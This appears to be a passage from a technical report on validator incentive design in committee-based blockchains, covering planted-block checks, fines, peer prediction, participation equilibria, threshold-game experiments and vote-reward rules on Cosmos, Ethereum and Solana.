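The draw also allows the proposer to plant an invalid block but doesn't require it. If a real block earns transaction fees on top of the usual reward, proposers will prefer real blocks, and the share of planted ones will fall below the designer's target. A small bonus for planting would correct this.

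Planted errors have to resemble those in a real attempt at theft. If proposers always plant a bad signature, members will learn to check signatures and skip the checks that take more computation.

Someone also has to record the evidence for the fines. If the whole committee votes blindly, any later proposer that records it will be fined too. Paying that proposer part of each other member's fine solves this. In a committee of ten with fines of 105, a proposer that receives half of the other nine fines collects about 470 and pays 105.

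### Copying another member's vote

A member can avoid the fine without checking blocks by waiting to see how the others vote. Tendermint members broadcast their votes openly, so a member that copies the majority will stay silent on a planted invalid block and vote for a valid one.

The usual solution is for each member to publish a hash of its vote plus a random string, then reveal the vote later. Elastico uses the same method for its random strings, and Zhao and colleagues suggest a scheme of this kind to keep reports independent. The extra messages slow down every block, which probably adds more delay than the planted blocks do.

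Fingerprints do not stop members from privately sharing the work of checking. If ten members take turns checking and share the result, each spends 0.2 per block on average instead of 2. An adversary that joins the group can also mislead the other nine when its turn comes.

The reward for accusers makes such groups less stable. The member who is checking can tell the others that a planted block is valid, let them vote for it, and collect their fines. If the whole fine goes to the accuser, the gain is 9 × 105 = 945. With such a reward, honest checking withstands coalitions in a single round, according to *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design*, but not necessarily over many rounds, because the group can expel the traitor. Expulsion costs the traitor 1.8 per block, which cancels the gain within 525 blocks, or about 22 minutes. Even with a fine of 10,005, the gain is gone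 in about 35 hours. Members who expect to serve together for months therefore have little reason to betray one another.

Opportunistic members could also try to police each other without fines, for example by blocking the chain for a few rounds whenever someone votes for an invalid block. The paper rejects this because adversaries could trigger the punishment whenever they liked.

### Honest members who pay fines

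A careful member sometimes approves an invalid block by mistake. If its software misses 1% of invalid blocks, then with a fine of 105 and 2% of blocks planted, it pays a fine about once every three and a half hours. These fines average 0.021 per round, or about 1% of the cost of checking. The average is nearly the same for every row in the fine table, because larger fines come with fewer planted blocks. Larger fines are riskier, however, because one mistake can wipe out thousands of rounds of profit. The chain also cannot collect more than the member has deposited.

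Shared software is a bigger danger. If most members run the same program and it has a bug, they will all approve the same planted block and pay fines at once, even though they all checked it. A chain can limit the damage by starting with small fines, but it then has to plant more blocks.

Some schemes also penalise members that reject a valid block. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) combined rewards for finding errors with penalties for false alarms. Such penalties stop members from collecting rewards by objecting to everything. But a member that is unsure about a block risks a penalty whether it accepts or rejects the block, unless it can abstain.

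### Comparing members' reports

A fine requires proof that the block was invalid, which can be hard to supply when checking means repeating a long computation, such as training a machine-learning model. Zhao and colleagues avoid this requirement by paying each member according to how its report compares with the others' reports, a technique called peer prediction.

In the main example, half of the tasks contain one of two kinds of harmless planted mark, called flags. Each member checks a random half of the work, so it finds any given flag half the time. It then reports "valid", "flag 1", "flag 2" or "invalid", and receives a score that depends on the report of another member, its peer. The designer finds the scores by linear programming.

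| Member's report | Peer reports "valid" | Peer reports the same flag | Peer reports the other flag | Peer reports "invalid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "valid" | +2.10 | n/a | n/a | −1.08 |
| a flag | −1.54 | +6.47 | −4.46 | −1.24 |
| "invalid" | −2.20 | n/a | n/a | +7.40 |

A member that reports "valid" when its peer reports either flag loses 7.16. One that reports "invalid" in the same situation gains 5.80.

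A quarter of the time, a lazy member that always reports "valid" meets a peer that found a flag, so it averages 0.75 × 2.10 − 0.25 × 7.16 = −0.22. A member that checked and found nothing meets such a peer only one time in six, because its own result makes a flag less likely. It averages 0.55, or 0.22 after an average checking cost of 0.33. Honest work therefore makes a profit while always reporting "valid" makes a loss, even if nobody ever cheats. Zhao and colleagues calculate that this holds until about 4.5% of the work is dishonest.

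With more than two members, each receives the average of its scores against all the others. Averaging matters because a single comparison is very noisy. In one comparison out of eight, an honest member misses a flag that its peer found and loses 7.16. If it were compared with only one peer per task, it would still be behind after 100 tasks about one time in five.

These incentives hold if the other members are honest. If everyone reports "valid" without checking, each member gets 2.10 per task at no cost, while honest members average 0.28. Nobody gains by deviating, so this is also an equilibrium, and a more attractive one. Whoever planted the flags could prevent this by revealing them afterwards and fining the members that didn't report them, but that brings back the question of who plants them.

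With these scores, the guarantee also holds for only one hostile member in a committee of 100, although larger payments would raise that number somewhat. Zhao and colleagues prove that no scoring rule based on pairs can give a group that shares its findings a strong reason to report its disagreements. They consider this fairly harmless because at least one member of the group has done the work, but in a large group, many votes then rest on one check.

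### Asking for proof of the work

A chain can do without planted errors by asking validators to prove that they did the computation. In *Proof of Diligence* (2024), validators called watchtowers rerun a rollup's transactions and compare their result with the posted one. Each watchtower then uses its own secret key to produce a proof from fingerprints of the new state and the execution trace, which is the sequence of intermediate values in the computation. The key prevents a watchtower from submitting someone else's proof.

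But *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proof shows only that the watchtower has the right fingerprints. The watchtower could have got them from another one. An operator can also do the computation once and submit proofs for many registered identities, so the rollup would pay for many checks when only one was done.

Anchuri and colleagues compare this with TRACE, a scheme in which each identity has to prove that it knows the trace. An operator can still reuse one execution across identities, but has to do separate proving work for each. Neither scheme stops an operator from buying the trace, and TRACE relies on the transfer costing more than the expected reward.

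They then ask how many independent operators such a reward can support. Running a node costs an operator c, and each identity costs a further d. If the total reward does not fall as identities are added, an equilibrium with one identity per operator requires

A ≤ 1 + 2d/c

where A is now the number of operators. For the rollup Arbitrum One, they estimate c at $1.00 an hour and d at $0.91, which allows only two operators. With three, the total reward would have to be at least $5.73 an hour to cover everyone's costs. Each operator would clear $1.00 before paying for its node, but one that registered a second identity would get half of the reward and clear about $1.05.

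Making the trace 16 times as long raises the limit to 29 operators, because each identity then costs about $14 an hour. The rollup would have to pay at least $435 an hour to cover that work.

A reward that shrinks when too many identities register is much cheaper. In an example from Anchuri and colleagues, it supports 30 operators for $90 an hour, but 15 operators with two identities each may also be an equilibrium. The reward also falls to zero if two extra identities register, so an attacker could stop everyone's pay for a few dollars an hour.

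## Getting out of the equilibrium in which nobody takes part

Almost every reward rule described so far leaves an equilibrium in which nobody works, for the same reason. Suppose the chain pays only when a block succeeds, the quorum is at least two, and no other member is working. A member who starts working cannot reach the quorum alone, so the block fails and the member bears the cost of working without earning anything. Every member therefore does better by staying idle. This argument doesn't depend on how the rule divides the reward, so it applies to equal, participation-based and role-based sharing, as well as payments to members drawn by lottery. It also applies to members who value the chain for its own sake, because they get that value only if the block succeeds. A larger reward does not help, since a lone worker never receives it.

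Chaidos and colleagues prove that nobody taking part is an equilibrium under each of their payment rules, but they regard it as an artifact of how they define the game and far from what happens in practice. Zhang treats it as a real failure that rewards for success cannot fix, and suggests coordinating entry or paying for preparation before success.

### Entering as a group

In the ten-member committee with a quorum of seven, if seven members start taking part together, each one's payoff rises from 0 to 3. On the sharded chain, the all-or-nothing rule requires 67 members in each of 30 shards, 2,010 in all, to start at once. If the chain added whichever shards succeeded, 67 members of one shard could start on their own, and each would gain 4.42 with participation-based sharing and 10,000 transactions.

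Chaidos and colleagues argue that general abstention is hard to sustain because any group of at least k validators could enter together and gain. This holds if everyone who enters also votes, but in their model a lottery selects only some of them. In the earlier example with 60 validators, a selection chance of 0.3 and a quorum of 13, a group of exactly 13 would produce a block only when the lottery selected all of them, about once in 6 million rounds. To gain, the group has to be much larger than the quorum, and how large depends on the reward.

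| Reward | Smallest group that gains by entering together | Absences that full participation can survive | Average payout per round if all 60 take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.45 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 5 | 44 | 16 | 87 |
| 10 | 36 | 24 | 174 |
| 20 | 32 | 28 | 347 |

A reward above the minimum therefore makes the committee easier to start and harder to disrupt, which the equilibrium condition alone does not show. But the benefit of raising the reward further shrinks quickly, and at a reward of 20 the group still has to be more than twice the quorum.

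The chain's founders can also run some validators themselves. If they keep 20 running whatever happens, then at a reward of 5 only 24 others have to enter together. Fund-raisers do something similar with seed money, which they collect before a campaign opens to the public. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), who tested theories of fund-raising in a real charity campaign, cite three professionals who recommended starting with 40%, 33% and at least 20% of the goal. On a blockchain, a drawback of seeding is that one owner then controls a third of the validators.

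A sign-up list is a less costly way out. Validators could register their intention to take part and begin only when the list reaches 44 names, so that nobody pays the full cost of running a machine while too few others have signed up. Attackers can use the same method. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) describes a public contract through which validators can offer to sign conflicting blocks. The attack goes ahead only once enough validators have enrolled to keep their own fines off the chain.

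### Leaving as a group

Full participation is a strong equilibrium if no group can make all its members better off by deviating together, for example by leaving. Chaidos and colleagues state that in their basic game, where validators have equal chances of selection and place no private value on the chain's success, full participation is a strong equilibrium whenever it is an equilibrium. Zhang proves the same for any independent selection chances, for validators who value the chain's success, and for rules that pay for registration as well as for work.

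If full contribution is a Nash equilibrium, no group of validators can gain by deviating from it together. Whatever a validator does, its expected payoff never falls when more of the others contribute. A deviating group can only reduce the number of contributors, so each member does no better than if it had made the same change alone. By the definition of a Nash equilibrium, that change would not have raised its payoff.

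Payments between the group's members cannot make the plan worthwhile either, because no member gains from it and so the group's total cannot rise. The usual definition leaves such payments aside. A bribe from outside or profits from an attack could still make the plan worthwhile, but neither model includes them. Zhang's result also assumes that committed validators cannot back out once the draw selects them.

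The proof depends on a fixed payment per contribution. If members instead divide a fixed pot, as in participation-based sharing, each extra worker lowers everyone else's pay. At 15,000 transactions per shard, all 100 members work and each gains 1.83 over idling. If 33 of them agreed to stay idle in return for a share of the proceeds, the shard would save 445 in optional costs and all 100 members could gain 6.29 each, but the committee's margin for failures would be used up.

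Strong equilibrium only means that no group can profit by leaving. At the minimum reward of 3.45, if one validator's machine breaks down, the other 59 lose by taking part. The third column of the table is a better guide to how stable the committee would be.

### Telling members what to do

An instruction from the protocol can give members a reason to expect the same thing of one another, as it did for the members told to check blocks by their position on a list. It works only if each member is better off following it when the others do too. Under equal sharing, an instruction to all ten members of the small committee does not meet this condition, but an instruction to seven of them does.

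The instruction also has to work when members have some doubt about each other. Each of the seven named members gains by working only if the other six will probably all work. With a share of 5 and a cost of 2, a member has to expect each of the others to follow the instruction at least 86% of the time. By the same calculation, a named worker in the sharded network with 15,000 transactions per shard has to expect each of 2,009 others to fail less than once in about 15,800 blocks, which is more confidence than any instruction can create.

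Paying only those who take part still leaves members unsure whether others will. In the lottery example with a reward of 5, telling all 60 validators to take part is enough if each expects about three-quarters of the others to comply. The sharding coordinator goes further by publishing which members hold matching lists, but members still have to believe that those it names will vote.

### Paying before the block succeeds

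The chain can remove the equilibrium in which nobody takes part by paying validators slightly more than their cost of taking part, whether or not the round succeeds. Suppose each of the 60 validators receives 1.01 for verified participation, which costs it 1, and those selected by the draw receive another 1 if the round succeeds. Each validator then gains by taking part, however few others it expects to join. If everyone takes part, the chain pays about 78 per round. With a success reward of 5 alone, it would pay 87, and nobody taking part would still be an equilibrium.

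Paying part of the reward up front also helps. With 0.5 up front and 5 on success, the chain pays 117 per round, and a group of 36 gains by entering together. A reward paid only on success has to be 10 to do the same, at a cost of 174, because it must compensate validators for the risk that others stay away. Payments up front remove some of that risk.

Paying validators to take part means that the chain pays even when they don't complete the task. If only 20 validators turn up, it pays them about 20 every round, although they complete the task about once in 800 rounds. Adversaries can also cover their costs by enrolling and then withholding their votes. The chain also has to verify that validators have prepared, not just that they have registered. In Zhang's game, where registering costs 1 and preparing costs 2, paying 1 for registration in advance creates an equilibrium in which everyone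 registers and does nothing, because each validator breaks even by registering and would lose 2 by preparing alone.

When the task is producing blocks, a chain on which nobody works cannot pay members for turning up or fine them for being absent, because it can record payments and fines only in blocks. The first payments have to come from outside, for example from a foundation that pays in another currency. If the task is an extra one on a chain that already runs, such as signing certificates for new users, the chain can make the payments itself.

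### What repeated rounds change

Committees meet every few seconds, so members can base their behaviour on what happened in earlier rounds. Suppose everyone in the ten-member committee works under equal sharing, but all stop for one block whenever somebody misses a vote. A member that shirks saves 2 and then loses the 3 it would have earned in the next block. Universal cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when the rounds repeat, though it is not one in a single round.

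Honest failures also trigger pauses. If each machine in a committee of ten fails in 1% of rounds, somebody is absent in nearly 10% of rounds, and the committee loses about 9% of its blocks to pauses. With 100 members, somebody is absent in 63% of rounds, and the threat loses force because a pause is likely whether or not a given member shirks. An adversary with one seat could also stop every second block by never voting.

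Repeating the game does not remove the equilibrium in which nobody takes part either. If every member plans to stay idle whatever the others do, one member's work changes nothing in this round or any later one. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) maps the equilibria of indefinitely repeated two-player games. Repetition adds infinitely many equilibria, but in most of the paper's cases nobody contributing is still one of them. Reciprocity also helps less in a threshold game than in a linear one, because a player who gives more may lead the other to give less.

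Their experiments had more than 1,600 participants in groups of two and four. In threshold games, groups whose members had unequal endowments earned less in total, probably because the players disagreed about how much each should give. Validators with very unequal stakes could disagree in the same way if a rule doesn't specify who does the work.

### Validators who copy what pays

Evolutionary models ask which equilibrium a population drifts towards when members switch to whatever has been earning more. Motepalli and Jacobsen apply this to a committee of honest and malicious validators, counting anyone who does not take part as malicious. They ran the process in a simulation program and did not write out the equation, but the standard one is the replicator equation. If z is the share of honest validators, and F_h and F_m are the average payoffs of honest and malicious ones, then

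rate of change of z = z · (1 − z) · (F_h − F_m)

Honest validators become more common while they earn more than malicious ones. With a voting cost of 1, a reward of 10, an attack gain of 100 and pay only for the winning side, the payoffs are

F_h = 10z − (1 − z)

F_m = −z + 110(1 − z)

if each validator meets an honest quorum in a share z of cases. The two are equal at z = 111/122, or about 91%. Above that share everyone ends up honest, and below it everyone ends up malicious. The table compares this threshold, and those for the other rules, with the simulations.

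| Rule | Honest share needed at the start | What the simulations found |
|---|---|---|
| Pay every validator | no share is enough | malicious validators took over from under 10% |
| Pay only the winning side | 91% | honesty survived about 10% malicious, not a third |
| The same, with a penalty of 100 | 66% | honesty survived a third malicious, not 49% |
| The same, with a penalty of 1,000 | 52% | a higher penalty made everyone honest sooner |

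The honest share has to start above one half, however large the penalty, because whichever side loses is penalised and the gain from an attack favours the malicious side. Motepalli and Jacobsen conclude that a chain's security depends on who its validators are at launch.

Chaidos and colleagues object that in the theoretical model, the validator under study cannot affect the outcome. That is fair for a very large committee, but it removes the pivotal member on whom equal sharing depends. The model also assumes that every round ends with an honest or malicious quorum, so a round in which too few people vote never occurs, and validators who stay offline can collect the gain from a successful attack. The model therefore shows how much the starting point matters, but it cannot be used to predict when a committee will stop voting.

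*On Blockchain We Cooperate* (Zhang and Tian, 2022) drops that assumption. Its validators also copy strategies that have paid, but each acts only if its side, honest or malicious, had a quorum in the previous round. With a quorum of 67, a committee of 100 that starts with at least 67 honest members ends up entirely honest, and one that starts with at least 67 malicious members ends up entirely malicious. If it starts with 34 to 66 honest members, neither side acts and nobody earns anything. The validators then have no successful strategy to copy, so the committee can stay stuck.

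### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have run threshold games with people for decades. Alberti and Cartwright (2010), in *Does the Endowment of Contributors Make a Difference in Threshold Public Games?*, pooled the comparable experiments, in which groups of five or ten played for 14 or 25 rounds. Typically, each of five people receives 55 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a common account. If the account reaches 125, everyone earns 50 more. Otherwise, everyone gets their contribution back.

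Groups usually reach the threshold in 40 to 60% of rounds. Weighted by the number of groups, the pooled results average about 55% for groups of five and 37% for groups of ten. The experiments also differ in their prizes and thresholds, and Alberti and Cartwright's regressions give mixed results on the effect of size itself. Groups of ten did 27 or 28 percentage points worse in two of the four regressions, but the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero in the other two.

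The size of the prize has a clearer effect. With a threshold of 125, groups succeeded in 33% of rounds when the prize was 30 each, 59% when it was 50 and 63% when it was 75. Among the pooled experiments, the closest match to a two-thirds quorum is a group of ten that had to put in 75% of everything it owned. Such groups succeeded in 10 to 40% of rounds.

Alberti and Cartwright then ran their own experiment with 24 groups of five students. Groups did worst when the threshold was 45% of their tokens, succeeding in 50% of rounds. Groups that needed 83% or 91% of their tokens succeeded in 65% and 71% of rounds, and those that needed only 36% or 18% succeeded in 60% and 70%. Nobody can free-ride when nearly everyone has to give nearly everything, and free-riding saves a member few tokens when the group needs few. The results are consistent with De Jaegher's calculation that a member is least likely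 to be pivotal at middling thresholds, but with four or five groups per setting, they are only suggestive evidence.

Earlier experiments found that refunds and rebates changed how much contributions varied but had little effect on how often groups succeeded. Alberti and Cartwright suspect that refunds matter most when everyone has to give nearly everything, because a contributor who can get a refund then risks nothing. Without a refund, that setting resembles games in which the smallest contribution decides the result, and groups generally fail to coordinate in those. A validator gets its deposit back but not the cost of running its machine, so a committee that needs a nearly unanimous quorum would probably do worse than these results suggest.

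Instructions had little effect. In one of the pooled experiments, groups that received a suggested contribution succeeded in 58% of rounds, and groups without one in 55%. The results were more encouraging in *A single-project meta-analysis of multiple threshold public goods games* (2024), which combines 17,136 decisions about giving to several competing projects. Groups coordinated better when one project stood out on its merits, when they had time to learn, and when they delegated the choice to an intermediary formally obliged to pass the money on, with about the same benefit from each. An instruction may add little when members already know what to aim for, and more when they have to choose among many equally good options, such as when any 67 of 100 members could form the quorum.

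Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, found that groups did worse when they did not know exactly where the threshold lay, especially when others could not make up for one low contribution. A committee knows its quorum, but when members are drawn at random, nobody knows how many validators must take part for enough of them to be selected.

In most of these experiments people choose how much to give, while a committee member either votes or doesn't. The binary threshold game is a closer match. Bolle and Spiller define it as a game in which at least k of n people must each pay a fixed cost. Bolle reports that the share of people who contribute in experiments rarely comes close to any of the predicted equilibria, and proposes that players act on their own beliefs about which outcome is efficient or fair. A reward slightly above the minimum calculated in earlier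 sections may therefore make cooperation an equilibrium without making people cooperate.

### From students to validators

Validators differ from these subjects in ways that mostly favour cooperation. A student decides again in every round, and giving nothing takes no effort, whereas a validator, as on Algorand, votes by default until its owner changes the software or switches it off. The students in Alberti and Cartwright's experiment earned an average of £10.70 over 25 rounds in the same group, while a validator can run for years. They saw only the group's total after each round, while validators can see who voted. Committee size works against cooperation, since a committee can have hundreds of members and no pooled experiment had more than ten people in a group.

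The success rates of around 50% are therefore weak evidence of whether a running committee will produce its next block. They are more relevant when owners must decide, for example, whether to join a new chain, restart after an outage that took most machines offline, or install software for an optional task. In each case, doing nothing is the default again, and an owner who expects too few others to act has the same reason to wait as a student with 55 tokens.

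## How running networks pay for votes, and what members do in response

Large blockchains that use voting pay for votes in different ways. Cosmos has shared most of the reward among all validators, whether or not they voted, and removed those that were absent too often. Ethereum pays less for late votes. Solana paid the same for late votes as for prompt ones until 2024, when it changed the rule because some validators were voting late on purpose. Algorand, as described earlier, pays only proposers.

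### Cosmos: nearly equal sharing, with removal for absence

On a Tendermint chain, the next proposer compiles the list of precommits, or signed final votes, for each block. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi explain that the voting software only supplies this list, and the application running on top of it decides what each validator earns.

*Balancing incentives in committee-based blockchains* (Baloochestani and Jehl, 2025) describes the rule that Cosmos used until 2024. Newly issued tokens made up about 90% of the reward, and the chain divided them among all validators by stake, whether or not they voted. The other 10% came from transaction fees. The proposer received up to 5% of the fees as a bonus, and the validators on the list shared the rest.

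This is nine parts equal sharing to one part participation-based sharing. A validator that never voted would lose only about a tenth of its income, so the network needs another incentive for validators to vote. The Cosmos software checks how many recent blocks include the validator's precommit. If the share falls below a minimum, the chain removes the validator from the committee for a set period and can destroy part of its deposit.

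The minimum is hard to set. If it is half of the last 10,000 blocks, a validator could skip 40% of its votes forever and lose only some fees. If every validator did so, a committee of 100 would cast 60 votes on average, too few for a quorum of 67. But a minimum above two-thirds could let hostile proposers get a validator removed even if it had voted every time. Adversaries with nearly a third of the stake also have nearly a third of the proposer turns. If they always left out that validator's precommits, its record would fall to about two-thirds and the chain would remove it.

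Other chains punish slowness as well as absence. On Hyperliquid, validators can vote to exclude a slow member, which then earns nothing until it applies to return, according to *Diagnosing High-Performance BFT Consensus via Mixture Modeling of Block Time Distributions* (2026). Aptos gives poor performers fewer turns as proposer but still counts their votes. The committee can therefore tolerate as many failures as before, but slow members can still delay blocks.

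Absent validators slow a chain for its users even when there are few enough for the chain to tolerate. In the test with 128 Tendermint validators mentioned earlier, crashing 42 of them cut capacity from 438 to 164 transactions per second, because the others had to wait out the turns of missing proposers.

### The wait for late precommits

Operators can let Tendermint's software skip the rest of its one-second wait for late votes once it has every precommit. But no fixed wait is long enough to be fair in all conditions. Amoussou-Guenou, Del Pozzo and others proved in 2018 that if the wait is shorter than the longest message delay, a slow but honest validator can go unpaid at any block. A rule that always pays exactly the members who took part is possible only if message delays have a known limit at all times. They propose lengthening the wait until it covers the delays.

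In one model of Tendermint, validators can also free-ride because they announce a decision separately from voting for it. A validator that sent no votes can see that the others have decided, broadcast the announcement and be paid. A proposed fix would pay a validator only if at least f + 1 announcements name it as a participant, where f is the largest possible number of adversaries. At least one of those announcements must then come from an honest validator.

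Tendermint's current software has no separate announcement and counts only precommits. But a member that copies the others' votes can still use the wait to add its own precommit to the list.

### Ethereum: less pay for late votes, none for collecting them

Ethereum divides its validators into 32 committees, each of which votes on one block. Under the reward formula that Baloochestani and Jehl use, a validator whose vote misses the next block but gets into a later one still earns about 78% of the full reward. The chain pays the other 22% only for votes that get into the next block, and reduces it in proportion to the share of the committee's votes missing from that block. If 10% of the votes are missing, each validator whose vote is included earns about 2.2% less.

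*Deep Diving Attestations*, a quantitative analysis of Ethereum's votes, found that 95.85% were included in the next block and about 1.2% in the one after. Even a voter who votes on time loses the part of the reward for promptness if the next proposer is offline or the chain discards its block, because the vote then has to wait for a later block.

Paying for prompt votes also discourages proposers from releasing their blocks late. A proposer can earn more by waiting, because it can include more valuable transactions. But validators have to vote four seconds into the slot, and if the block hasn't arrived they vote for its predecessor. *Time is Money* (2023) found that the share of votes for a block drops steeply when the proposer signs it late. At the time, validators did not seem to be delaying their blocks for profit.

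The formula pays for voting and proposing, but not for combining votes. In groups of about 500 validators, a random draw selects 16 on average to collect the others' signatures and merge them. Only one of the 16 needs to do this, so the job is a threshold public good with a threshold of one, and each aggregator can leave it to the rest. Aggregators lose a little through the scaling if their group's votes go missing, but the more important reason they do the job is probably that the standard software does it by default, as it does with voting on Algorand.

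### Solana: validators that waited for the others

Solana aims to produce a block every 0.4 seconds, and the chain sometimes splits into competing forks before validators have agreed. A validator that votes for the losing fork must wait before voting on the winning one and earns nothing for the blocks it misses.

Until November 2024, a validator earned one credit for each block it voted for that became final, as long as the vote arrived within about two and a half minutes of the block. Roughly every two days, the chain divided newly issued currency among validators in proportion to their stake times their credits. *Timely Vote Credits* (Ischo, 2023), the proposal that changed this rule, explained that the most profitable strategy was to wait until a block was final before voting for it, because a validator that did so never backed the wrong fork.

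Late voters free-ride on other members' judgement. Prompt voters risk backing the wrong fork, and late voters use those votes to see which fork is safe. If everyone waited for others to vote first, the chain would halt. Ischo estimated that validators with about 7.5 million SOL, roughly 2% of the total stake, were deliberately delaying their votes. Some had done so for over a year, and their number was growing.

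The new rule, Timely Vote Credits, awards 16 credits for a vote that lands within two slots and one credit less for each further slot, down to a minimum of one. The first draft dates from September 2022. Holders of 53% of the stake took part in a ballot on the measure in April 2024, and 98.4% of the yes and no votes were in favor. Rated's *Vote latency is now part of the Solana Effectiveness Rating* (2024) gives the activation date as 26 November 2024.

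Ischo had proposed a maximum of 8 credits. His analysis of past votes suggested that a higher maximum would make the penalty for each slot of delay too small to stop deliberate waiting. Developers nevertheless raised the maximum to 16 in March 2024, according to a timeline published just before activation in *Feature Gate Spotlight* (Starry, 2024). The table shows what a vote earned under each version, as a share of the maximum.

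| Slots until the vote lands | Old rule | Proposed maximum of 8 | Adopted maximum of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 88% | 94% |
| 6 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 9 | 100% | 13% | 56% |
| 17 or more | 100% | 13% | 6% |

Suppose a prompt voter misses 2% of its credits by backing losing forks, and a late voter misses none. Under the old rule, the late voter earned about 2% more credits. Under the new one, a vote that lands in the third slot earns 94% of the maximum, so the prompt voter earns more, at 98%. Waiting would earn more only if prompt voters missed more than about 6% of their credits, or 12.5% with the proposed maximum of 8. A well-connected validator can still watch the others for one slot without losing credits, because votes that land in the second slot earn the maximum. Ischo chose this margin so that validators far from the others would not lose money.

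Evidence of the rule's effect is indirect. *Agave v21 update*, from Helius, a company that runs Solana infrastructure, reports that the share of slots in which the proposer failed to produce a block had been between 2% and 5% for years, then fell to nearly zero for most well-run validators from about November 2024. Helius names the new rule as one cause. Another is a change made a few days later that spread the work of paying rewards over several blocks. The rule also targets late votes rather than skipped slots.

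Little can have changed for most validators. *Timely Vote Credits*, by Anza, which develops Solana's main validator software, reports that almost all validators in every region already averaged a vote latency of about one slot.

Starry describes another trick that is still slightly profitable under the new rule. A validator that has been offline can vote for old blocks that the others have already confirmed. These votes earn about one credit each but add nothing to the chain's security, because a vote for a recent block also counts for all the blocks before it.

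### What a vote costs on Solana

Each vote on Solana used to be a transaction with a fee, which a validator could avoid by not voting. The fee was 0.000005 SOL, or 2.16 SOL for voting in every slot of a 432,000-slot epoch, according to *Does Delegation Deliver?* (2026). Every validator paid the same fee, so it weighed most on small ones, as the fixed cost of a job did on Algorand. The Solana Foundation covers voting costs for eligible new validators for a year if they meet performance requirements.

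On 21 October 2026, Solana switched to a new voting protocol, Alpenglow. Validators now send votes directly to one another and combine them into certificates, as Helius explains, so a vote is no longer a transaction. Instead of a fee for each vote, validators pay an admission fee each epoch, according to EconoTimes' *Solana Validators Adopt Anza's Alpenglow Upgrade Targeting 150-Millisecond Finality* (2026). In this report's terms, the voting fee is now a mandatory cost rather than an optional one. Skipping a vote no longer saves a fee, so seated members have a better reason to vote, but a small validator still has to earn back a fixed charge.

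### Attacks on another validator's income

A proposer can reduce a rival's pay by leaving out its vote. A voter can reduce a proposer's pay by withholding its vote, because proposers usually earn a bonus for the votes they include. Baloochestani and Jehl call the first vote omission and the second vote delay, and group them as denial-of-profit attacks. An attacker might accept a loss to drive a competitor out. Many large validators publish their returns to attract customers, so even a small drop can damage them.

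Ordinary equilibrium analysis asks only whether the attacker gains, so Baloochestani and Jehl add two measures:

effectiveness = the share of its reward that the victim loses ÷ the attacker's share of the stake

cost = the attacker's loss ÷ the victim's loss

A cost of 1 means the attacker loses as much as it destroys. If the cost is negative, the attack is profitable, so following the protocol is not an equilibrium.

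Suppose the voters on a block share 100 tokens in proportion to their stake, and the proposer gets a bonus of up to 12.5 tokens, scaled by the share of votes it includes. If the proposer leaves out a validator with 10% of the stake, the validator loses 10 tokens and the proposer loses 1.25, which is 0.125 tokens for each token the validator loses. If the validator instead withholds its vote to hurt the proposer, it loses 10 tokens to make the proposer lose 1.25, which is 8 tokens for each token the proposer loses. The payments are identical in both cases because the chain records only that a vote is missing.

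Baloochestani and Jehl prove from this that the cost of one attack is always the inverse of the cost of the other, so no reward formula can make both expensive. Under this simple rule, the costs are equal only if the bonus equals the entire reward for voters, which would pay proposers far too much for their work. Networks therefore use other mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Network | Effect on leaving votes out | Effect on withholding votes |
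|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus only for votes beyond the quorum | Cosmos until 2024 | costs the proposer more | does the proposer more harm |
| Rewards scaled by votes included | Ethereum | costs the proposer more | does large proposers more harm |
| Reduced pay for late votes | Ethereum | harms the victim less | costs the voter less |
| Part of the reward paid to everyone | Cosmos | harms the victim less | costs the voter less |
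| Separate members who combine votes | Ethereum | needs a seat in both roles | none |

Only the last one escapes the trade-off, because it makes omission harder without changing anyone's pay.

### Results for Cosmos and Ethereum

The old Cosmos rule returned a missing validator's fees to a pool shared by all validators, including the proposer that left it out. If a block pays 1,000 tokens, of which 100 are fees, and a proposer with 20% of the stake leaves out a validator with 5%, the excluded validator's fee share of 4.75 tokens goes back to the pool. The proposer receives 0.95 of it. Its bonus falls by 0.75, but it recovers 0.15 of that through the pool. Overall, the proposer gains 0.35 tokens and the excluded validator loses 4.48. A proposer with 5% of the stake would lose 0.48 by doing the same.

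Omitting votes was therefore profitable for any proposer with more than about 14% of the stake. If a proposer with 20% always omitted one member's votes, that member would lose about 1.8% of its income. A bonus of 14.1% of the fees instead of 5% would have made both attacks unprofitable, while still being only 1.4% of the total reward. With a bonus of 21%, an attacker would lose at least half as much as its victim.

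Cosmos, by contrast, abolished the bonus in 2024. Baloochestani and Jehl warn that this probably makes leaving out votes more attractive. If the rest of the rule had stayed as they describe it, any proposer would now gain by doing so, however small its stake. Each chain's application sets its own rule, so an auditor should check the code the chain is running before relying on this result.

Harmony, a sharded chain, divides rewards among recorded voters and redistributes the shares of absent members. Hemati and Shajari found that this gives the proposer a reason to omit votes, which is the weakness of participation-based sharing described earlier.

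On Ethereum, following the protocol is always an equilibrium in this model. An attacker can leave out a victim's vote only if it controls both the proposer and one of the members who combine the votes, and the victim can still get its vote into a later block. With 15% of the stake, an attacker can reduce any other validator's reward by 3%. If the attacker and victim have equal stakes, the attacker loses 2.1% of its own reward, or about 0.7 units for each unit the victim loses.

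Baloochestani and Jehl suggest raising the proposer's bonus from 0.125 to 0.183 of the voters' reward, which would keep the cost of both attacks between 0.8 and 1.2 for almost all stake sizes. (One passage of the paper gives the present bonus as 0.05, but only 0.125 fits its 2.1% figure.)

They also suggest lowering the target from 16 aggregators per group to 8, which makes it less likely that the attacker controls one. For an attacker with 15% of the stake, the damage would fall from 3% to about 2.3%. But this relies on members who aren't paid for the job. If half of those drawn skipped it, a group of 500 would have no aggregator about 1.8% of the time with a target of 8, compared with 0.03% with a target of 16.

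Solana also limits the damage by accepting votes in later blocks. Starry adds that a proposer that leaves out votes loses the fees from those votes, and that anyone can see a persistent pattern on-chain and retaliate. He is more concerned that proposers have a reason to include large validators' votes first, to strengthen the proposers' own fork. Large validators would then earn more per unit of stake, which would attract more delegated stake to them.

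### Why an omission is hard to prove

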